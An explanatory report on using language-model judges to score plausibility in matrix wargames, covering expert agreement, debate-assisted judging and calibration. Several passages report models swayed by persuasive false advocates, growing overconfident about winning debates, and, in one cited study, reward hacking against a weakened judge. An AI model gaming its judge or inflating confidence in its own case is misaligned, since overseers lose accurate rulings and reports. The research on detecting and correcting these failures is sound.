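On tasks with clear criteria, judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 examples of models' attempts to find scientific laws. On one criterion, pairs of experts agreed at a kappa of 0.62 to 0.88, and the judge agreed with their combined label at 0.77. On another, the experts' kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the judge's was at the bottom of that range. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because combining the labels removes some of the experts' individual errors. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average,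 which was 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

Agreement can fall sharply on unusual material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts on 66 to 96 per cent of items across 13 studies, with a median of 83 per cent. But in one study it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. Players in matrix games often propose things nobody has tried, so good results on routine cases may not carry over to these games.

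Arguments are also harder to score than facts, partly because the criteria are broad. In 2024, Nailia Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that language models of the time agreed moderately well with experts on most dimensions of argument quality. In the larger comparison by Ocampo and colleagues, the best model matched about half of people's choices between arguments, but there was no human baseline. Miyaguchi and Johnston point out that "Quality" in their debate competition can cover factual accuracy, supporting evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness. A judge and an annotator may disagree because they are checking different things.

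For a game, comparing a judge's rulings with those of experts can show whether it is a reasonable substitute for them. Suppose several wargamers rule on the same 40 actions without conferring, and their odds differ by 15 points on average. A judge whose odds differ from theirs by 16 points is about as good a substitute as another wargamer. If the wargamers differed from each other by only 5 points, the same judge would be a poor substitute. Epstein's planned audit has two wargamers, which gives only one human pair to compare, so adding two more would give a much better measure of how much experts differ. Even with four, the audit can't show whether the march would succeed.

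### How reporting choices change the figure

Researchers can get several different agreement figures from one set of rulings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed 24 papers and found that most did not explain how they handled ties, unreadable answers and refusals to rule. In their example, a person and a model judge each decide whether 100 items meet a criterion, and either may answer "cannot assess". The table shows the agreement under three ways of treating that answer.

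| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either gives this answer | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Each treatment measures something different. Dropping the items shows how well the model does when both it and the human judge are willing to rule, which could make a model that avoids every difficult case look excellent. A matrix game usually needs a ruling on every action, so researchers should also report how many items they dropped.

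Rao and Callison-Burch show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, three common correlation measures (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's) always give the same number, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which way a judge errs. If experts would pass 50 of 100 plans, a strict judge might pass 30 of those 50 and none of the others, while a lenient judge might pass all 50 and 20 of the others. Both agree with the experts on 80 plans and have a kappa of 0.6, but the strict judge rejects 20 sound plans and the lenient one passes 20 unsound plans. Publishing four counts would show this difference: plans passed by both the judge and the experts, failed by both, passed only by the judge, and passed only by the experts.

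Whether a judge passes a test can depend on the choice of statistic. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports about humanitarian emergencies, set a threshold of 0.7 for agreement with people but didn't specify the statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 on items from reports by professionals and 0.47 on items from AI-written reports.

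Norman and colleagues report an even larger gap on the chatbot answers in MT-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute gaps like this to agreement by chance, but 85 per cent agreement on evenly split verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70, so chance can't easily explain the whole gap. Ties may account for much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

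### An audience as the standard

Audience opinion is a natural standard for competitive debate. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, each about 600 words long. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and older computer systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers gave 23 models nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

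One study compared models with people as judges of speeches in two ways. First, it replaced one rater with a model in pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, and checked whether agreement rose or fell. Several models agreed with the other rater as well as a typical person did, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more. Second, it compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly, and larger ones generally did better, although OpenAI's o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

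The models' scores differed from people's even when the rankings were similar. The stronger models gave lower scores overall and exaggerated the gap between good and bad speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human raters both gave the expert debaters about 4 on average. But Qwen gave speeches written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

This matters if a referee converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a score of 1 means a 10 per cent chance and each extra point adds 20 percentage points, so that a 5 means 90 per cent. The model's scores would then give the GPT-2 speeches 20 per cent, while people's scores would give them nearly 60. The gap would not affect a referee who only needed to know which of two speeches was better.

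Five of the best judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, and Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been responding to the speeches' tidy structure. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer GPT-4.1's speeches.

The two small judges in Tiwari's study were consistent but agreed poorly with people. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain this, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The judges also scored answers too high, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. They did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, and much worse on reasoning, with 0.08 and 0.13. The study is weak evidence about leading models, because the judges had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and the answers came from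 a version of GPT-2.

Tiwari's two judges agreed with each other (0.53) more than either agreed with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of scoring guides without using any human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. A designer who revises a scoring guide based only on how well the judges agree with each other may therefore make them more alike without making them more accurate.

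Audience ratings can show whether a model reacts to a speech as listeners do. For a matrix game, a close match could be a fault, because an audience may love the detailed story about the Home Rule Bill, while a plausibility judge should mark it down for that detail.

### Answers that the judge can't look up

Judges that match people's preferences about equally well can differ widely on questions with known answers. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people 84 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that Llama picked the right one 66 per cent of the time and Gemini 96 per cent.

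Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges a harder test, in which they had to find the right answer by relying on what others told them. The questions were difficult ones about science-fiction stories. Two debaters could read the story, and each defended one of two answers over three rounds. The judge saw the debate but not the story. Software marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge knew which quotations were real. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

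| Judge | Question only | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story got about 92 per cent right, so debate closed much of the gap. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the other debater. But making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered accuracy.

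Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to debate copies of itself and rewarded it for convincing the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
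| An adviser for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Both advisers together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points gained came from showing the judge both sides, and at most two came from the replies. A matrix-game designer can get most of this benefit by showing the judge the strongest case against an action alongside the case for it.

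*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate change much less accurately after a lone, confident adviser argued for the wrong side. Debate between the two sides misled it less, though which side spoke first still affected its judgments.

### Debates with nothing hidden

In these early experiments on stories, the debaters could quote a text the judge had never seen. In a matrix game, the judge usually has the same briefing as the players, so debaters can help only by pointing out something the judge has missed. Newer experiments with stronger models have tested debates in which the judge and debaters have the same information, and the early gains have only partly held up.

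In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with the proposer arguing alone, measuring accuracy with equal weight on correct and incorrect solutions. The critic helped in three of five pairings, by 14 to 16 points with the main prompt, and made no clear difference in the other two. The three included Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4.5 as judge.

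The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often with a critic than without one. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests having a strong model write the objections and telling the judge in its prompt to check each one against the briefing.

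Replies from the two sides again added almost nothing, but a weak judge may need them more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge was more reliable when it read a critique along with the answer, and even more reliable when it also read a reply to the critique.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on little-known facts about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true and a false statement, with no hidden text. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people held a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. The prompts for the models in the table contained no such belief.

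| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy, but a clever false argument could lower it considerably.

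Debate improved people's accuracy, but they had started out worse than guessing and did not clearly end up doing better than guessing. After the debate, 53 of 92 people (58 per cent) answered correctly, with an uncertainty range of about 47 to 68 per cent. Among people who heard a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent. That group had less to correct at the start, and the nine-point difference between the two groups at the end could be due to chance.

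When their instructions contained a false belief, some models became less accurate after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. In a game, a judge should accept the fictional facts in its briefing whatever the players say. But if the briefing contains a mistake, a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 is unlikely to correct it in response to an argument.

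The experiment also supports Mouat's advice to keep votes secret. Discussion in small groups left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63 per cent before and 62 after. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. The loss came mainly from panels in which most of the judges had a correct belief in their prompts. Accuracy on those panels dropped from 93 to 82 per cent. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

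A plausibility judge needs to recognise false claims and resist persuasive advocates, and questions with known answers can test whether it does both. A game designer could test this directly by planting false statements in some players' arguments, such as a claim of fair summer weather when the briefing sets the game in February, and counting how many the judge catches. This test would not measure whether the judge gives the right odds when every stated fact is true.

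### Questions without consensus

Some questions in a game have no settled answer even in principle, such as whether a governor's order is just. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people are likely to disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, political controversies and open scientific questions. Where they had records of people's answers, they mostly chose questions on which at most about 70 per cent had agreed.

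Five models, the newest from 2024, answered questions directly, judged written answers for opposite sides, and judged debates. They could always choose a neutral answer or a tie. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but all five took sides more often when they compared two written answers. On most kinds of question, they were also less neutral when they judged debates. Changing the debaters hardly changed how often a judge declared a tie, so the tendency to declare ties seems to come from the judge.

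Picking a winner can still be reasonable. The prompt's criteria for the better answer were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and one side can argue better on a question that has no right answer. Adjudicators in competitive debate regularly make this kind of decision. But it is a mistake to conclude that a side is right because it argued better.

Radharapu and colleagues also knew how people's answers were split on some of the questions. The judges that took sides most consistently matched that split worst. Suppose 14 of 25 people say that a man who stopped to help a stranger caused a later accident, and 11 say he didn't. A judge that answers "yes" on every run agrees with the majority but doesn't show that people are almost evenly divided.

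A game still needs one number to compare with the die, and a single score is appropriate when the question is whether something will happen. Whether a governor's order is just has no probability, so the facilitator can leave that question to the players and ask the judge whether the garrison will obey the order. If obedience depends on whether the soldiers think the order is just, the judge should estimate how their opinions divide instead of choosing a side itself.

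Requiring a single number can also make people who agree appear to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines cases in which a rater finds several ratings reasonable but may select only one, and finds that people and models make this choice differently. A wargamer and a judge might both think any estimate from 50 to 70 per cent is fair for the march. If the wargamer writes down 50 and the judge 70, an audit will record a 20-point disagreement. Asking both for the range they would accept, as well as a single figure for the die, would show that they agree.

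## Calibrating plausibility scores

A referee who rolls dice against a judge's score of 70 per cent assumes that actions with that score would succeed about seven times in ten. The judge is calibrated if every score it gives matches the success rate in this way.

### Ten statements and their outcomes

To check calibration, group the judge's statements by the probability it gave and compare each group with what happened. Suppose a judge gives probabilities for ten real events:

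| Stated probability | Events | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the 90 per cent group, the three events that happened contribute 0.01 each and the two that didn't contribute 0.81 each, for a total of 1.65. In the 40 per cent group, the one event that happened contributes 0.36 and the four that didn't contribute 0.16 each, for a total of 1.00. The Brier score is therefore 2.65/10, or 0.265, where 0 would be perfect.

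A score like this needs a reference point, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the base rate, the overall share of events that happened. Here that is 40 per cent, and a judge that said "40 per cent" every time would score 0.24. Saying "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. The judge did worse than both, even though it could tell the likelier events from the less likely ones. Its score breaks down as

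0.24 − 0.04 + 0.065 = 0.265

The 0.04 is the credit for telling the groups apart. Each group's share differs from the overall 40 per cent by 20 percentage points, and 0.2² is 0.04. The 0.065 is the penalty for poor calibration, the average of 0.3² and 0.2².

Even if the judge gave the same ten figures on every run, so that its noise floor was zero, its Brier score would still be 0.265. Averaging those runs would leave the score unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4 made forecasts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), combining three answers reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies only from 0.104 to 0.100.

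Ten events are far too few to test calibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated judge, there is about an 8 per cent chance that three or fewer of the five events it rated at 90 per cent would happen. With 100 statements rated at 70 per cent, the share that proved true would still typically differ from 70 per cent by four or five points.

Jones gives wargamers a quiz, devised by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, that uses a rescaled Brier score. Players answer a question and state their confidence from 5 to 10. The score is 25 points minus 100 times the squared error, so a player who says 7 gains 16 points for a right answer and loses 24 for a wrong one. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time gains 4 points on average by saying 7, but loses 5 by saying 10. Players do best on average by stating their confidence honestly, which is the main reason to prefer this rule to counting right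 answers.

Language models forecast real events reasonably well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested them on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. Their Brier scores fell between 0.18 and 0.22, and the leading commercial models scored about as well as prediction-market prices. The models were also better calibrated than the market. Newer models may do better, but these results are little evidence of how well models estimate the odds of fictional events, such as a forced march in an invented war.

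### Repairs and the data they need

The simplest correction is to adjust for a judge's average leniency or severity, which differed widely between models in the essay audit. The judge in the example gives an average probability of 65 per cent, but 40 per cent of the events happened. Subtracting 25 percentage points from every estimate changes 90 and 40 to 65 and 15, and lowers the Brier score from 0.265 to 0.203.

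Correcting the judge's average error takes few labels when experts give them as probabilities. If the gaps between the judge's probabilities and the experts' have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 25 labels give an estimate of the average gap with a standard error of about 4 points. Real outcomes are noisier because each is either 0 or 100 per cent, so the same precision takes well over 100 of them.

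Subtraction can produce impossible figures, such as −15 per cent for a judge that said 10. It also can't help a judge that is too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. Refitting the log-odds solves both problems. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 and −2.2 at 10. The refit, known as Platt scaling, uses a slope and an intercept:

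new log-odds = (*a* × old log-odds) + *b*

A program chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit the known outcomes. In the example they are 0.69 and −1.11, which turn 90 per cent into 60 and 40 into 20, and would turn a stated 70 per cent into 37. The slope *a* is below 1 because the judge's scores were too far apart, and the intercept *b* is negative because they were too high overall. The Brier score falls to 0.20, but a fair test would use events that were not used in the fitting.

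Platt scaling cut the calibration gap of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Brier scores improved more in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), where refitting lowered them by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200 after refitting. If it was one of those four models, its Brier score before refitting was at least 0.277, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50 per cent" every time.

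A refit with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores, so it can't make a judge better at telling good plans from bad ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that refitting often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 while the Brier score stayed high, which means the calibrated scores were still not very informative.

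Fitting a slope and intercept also takes more data than fitting a simple shift. The forecasting system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does not adjust the outside forecasts it uses until 150 outcomes are known. A correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. The model in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and underconfident on questions from an economic database, so the researchers gave each source its own intercept. A game designer might similarly need separate intercepts for military and political actions.

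Judges that only pass or fail arguments need a different repair. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of sound arguments (its sensitivity) and fails 80 per cent of unsound ones (its specificity). If 60 of 100 arguments are sound, it passes 54 of those and 8 of the other 40, so the observed pass rate is 0.62. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to work backwards:

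true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 20 of the 100 arguments were sound, the judge would pass 34, and the formula would correct 0.34 to 0.20.

People have to label some sound and some unsound arguments to measure how often the judge errs on each kind. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a slightly worse judge, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95 per cent interval narrower than 0.1, even with unlimited rulings by the judge. They suggest labelling about ten arguments of each kind first, then using most of the remaining labels on the kind that adds more uncertainty.

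The formula is unreliable for weak judges. For the lenient judges that AICET described, the denominator is about 0.21, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by nearly five. The error rates also have to hold for the new arguments. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that rates measured on one model's answers apply to another's. If players learned to write more persuasively and specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the old correction would give 0.66 instead of 0.60. Even a perfect correction gives only the number of sound arguments and does not identify them.

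### How many labels to buy

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared keeping only the most accurate judges on a panel with keeping all of them, recalibrating the combined score in both cases. Performance improved sharply at about 30 labels. On one benchmark, the full panel reached a given standard with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300.

On JudgeBench, rescaling the panel's vote share raised accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent, but this result is probably misleading. Rescaling a single number can change the threshold between the two verdicts, but it can't separate two items with the same vote share. Most likely, nearly every item in the data had the same correct label, so the program only had to learn to give that answer. Li's check with random labels doesn't rule this out, because random labels aren't nearly all the same.

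Li's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that with unlimited labels, adding a judge can never make a well-calibrated panel worse. A judge that is right only 30 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, since the program can reverse its votes. The practical question is how many labels the program needs to learn that a judge is usually wrong.

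*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares ways of combining the verdicts of seven judges on four benchmarks. Simple methods learn roughly one weight per judge, while a table learns a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. If seven judges can each answer "A", "B" or "tie", there are 2,187 patterns, and most will never appear among a few hundred labels. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and label budget, and clearly lower error in 11. The table did better on artificial data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, but only once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

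The next table shows how much the simple methods gained from more labels. The error is the mean squared error, which for the three benchmarks that compare pairs of answers is the Brier score. (SummEval uses ratings.)

| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Error with fewest | Error with most | Other labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 to 800 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 600 |
| LLMBar | 20 to 300 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 200 |
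| SummEval | 32 to 800 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 384 |
| Arena100K | 50 to 400 | 0.238 | 0.232 | 400 |

Only LLMBar improved much. The small label counts leave out the 200 to 600 labels that every run also used to order the judges and choose a method. Zhu and colleagues suggest using about a quarter of the labels for ordering the judges, half for fitting and a quarter for choosing between the results.

A matrix game with one judge involves far fewer choices. A few dozen expert rulings should be enough to correct the judge's severity, but it would be reasonable to wait for 100 or more before fitting a slope. After that, further rulings are probably more useful for testing the corrected judge than for refining the correction.

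### Checks that need no outcomes

A designer can check a judge's probabilities for consistency without knowing the outcome. For example, the probabilities that a march succeeds and that it fails must add up to 100 per cent. If a judge gives 70 per cent for success and, when asked separately, 60 per cent for failure, at least one figure is wrong.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on 480 pairs of opposite statements, such as that one sentence follows from another and that it doesn't. The two probabilities in each pair should total 1. Totals from Jev, the model that returns probabilities directly, were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would explain. Totals from Qwen3.8-27B were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-token probabilities. With the second method, Qwen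 rejected both statements in 196 of the pairs. Designers should therefore run this check before relying on token probabilities.

A model's separate estimates for success and failure can also be merged. Suppose it gives 70 per cent for success and 60 per cent for failure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats the second figure as 40 per cent for success and in effect averages the log-odds of 70 and 40 per cent, which gives about 55.5 per cent.

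Another rule, which applied to the Home Rule argument, is that a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule on 50 items, and the other two models listed broke it 5 and 10 per cent of the time. All five did much worse on a test of whether the probability moves the right way as a factor gets stronger, moving it the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. An example in a game would be lowering an attack's odds of success when the player sends more troops.

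A model may do well on conjunctions partly because it is familiar with a famous puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev the original puzzle, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 trials, but it was wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version with the same logic. Designers should therefore write their own conjunctions based on the game's briefing.

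A more demanding check breaks a question into cases. Suppose a judge gives a 60 per cent chance that the road is dry, an 80 per cent chance of success if it is, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The overall chance of success must then be (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3), or 60 per cent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for each of these figures in separate requests. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the calculated one.

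All seven models did well when the prompt stated every probability and the task was mostly arithmetic. Some models had much larger gaps when the evidence was verbal and the claim depended on several linked facts, which is closer to an argument in a matrix game. On those items, the average gap in log-odds was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.80 is, for example, the difference between 50 and 69 per cent.

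Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap overall, but Gemini's largely persisted across wordings, while GLM's mostly varied with them. Averaging several answers should therefore reduce GLM's gap.

Within every model, answers tended to be further from the truth when the gap between the direct and calculated answers was larger, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a referee can still use the gap to find doubtful rulings during a game. The judges' own confidence didn't allow this in Epstein's experiment, where none ever reported being unsure. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When it was large, Gemini's calculated answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4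 Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

Passing these checks doesn't make a judge calibrated, since one that always answered "50 per cent" would pass the negation, conjunction and case checks.

### Debaters who both expect to win

The debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran are a coherence check on a larger scale. The debaters usually failed it because both sides expected to win. Each model may have had reason to think it was the better debater, so the researchers had models debate identical copies of themselves and told them they were doing so. One side of a motion may still be easier to argue, but this raises one copy's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's, so their average confidence in winning should be exactly 50.

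| Opponent | Average confidence after opening speeches | After closing speeches | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| An identical copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The models were less confident against copies of themselves, so some of their original confidence may have come from believing they were better than their rivals. But 64 per cent is still too high, and it rose by 11 points over the debate. Even models that had just read that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent became more confident.

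The models were instructed to bet from 0 to 100 and to think of the bet in dollars, so the figures may not be pure probabilities, since someone with a slight edge might reasonably bet a lot. But the bets averaged exactly 50 when the prompt included the odds, which suggests that the models mostly treated the bet as a probability.

The model jury that awarded the opposition 71.7 per cent of the debates between different models consisted of two copies each of three models from 2024 and 2025. It was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of those debates. Prasad and Nguyen's main result doesn't depend on these verdicts. Even if the jury was right and the opposition had a 72 per cent chance of winning, the side defending the motion should have put its own chance at 28 per cent.

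The debaters were models from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the self-debate test with current ones. Newer experiments on groups of models that work together had similar results. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points during discussions that ended in the right answer and by 10.5 in those that ended in a wrong one. Groups that were wrong still finished nearly 90 per cent confident. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate between small models narrowed the already small gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. For one Qwen model, the gap was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after it had reviewed its answer alone.

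Colleagues can reasonably become somewhat more confident when they agree, unlike opponents in a contest that only one side can win. But a referee shouldn't treat a model's confidence in its own case as evidence for that case, particularly after a long argument.

### Reference data for a game

Testing calibration requires outcomes from outside the matrix game. Within the game, the judge's score sets the odds of the die roll, so actions scored at 70 per cent succeed about 70 per cent of the time even if the score was unreasonable.

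Resolved forecasting questions are the only large supply of real questions for testing calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket. The questions must have resolved after the judge's training data ends, and the judge must not be able to search for the answers. Good results show that the judge's probabilities are calibrated on questions of that kind, but not that it weighs players' arguments well, because the questions include no arguments. A designer could test this by having one model write reasons to expect each event and another write objections, then checking whether the judge's Brier score improves after it reads them.

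Historical cases are closer to what happens in a wargame. A designer could turn the records of real marches and sieges into briefings, with the reasons and objections that officers gave at the time. But the model may remember how they ended. Potash replaced the names in one set of factual claims with invented ones to prevent this, but a famous campaign may be recognisable from its outline. The model is less likely to recognise obscure cases, and asking it afterwards to name the event would catch some of those it does recognise.

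The choice of cases can also bias a calibration test. Historians write more about daring marches that worked than about those that were called off, so a sample from popular books will make bold plans look too likely to succeed. Such a sample can still show whether a judge gives higher odds to the plans that worked. A sample can support a claim about calibration only if the designer takes every case from some complete record, such as all the marches in one army's files.

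Of these sources, only blind expert panels can use the game's own actions. Several wargamers separately set odds for the same actions, without seeing the judge's figures or the die roll, and the designer compares the judge's odds with their median. This comparison is enough to correct the judge's severity and to support the claim that its odds match those of experienced referees, but, as with any expert standard, it doesn't show that the odds are right.

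A designer with a modest budget could use forecasting questions to check whether the judge's probabilities are exaggerated, and a panel of experts to set how strict its scores should be for the game. The two checks may disagree. If, for example, the judge is calibrated on forecasts but scores game actions 15 points higher than the experts do, either the experts are too strict or the players' arguments raise the judge's scores too much. Having the judge score the same actions without the arguments would help to tell which.
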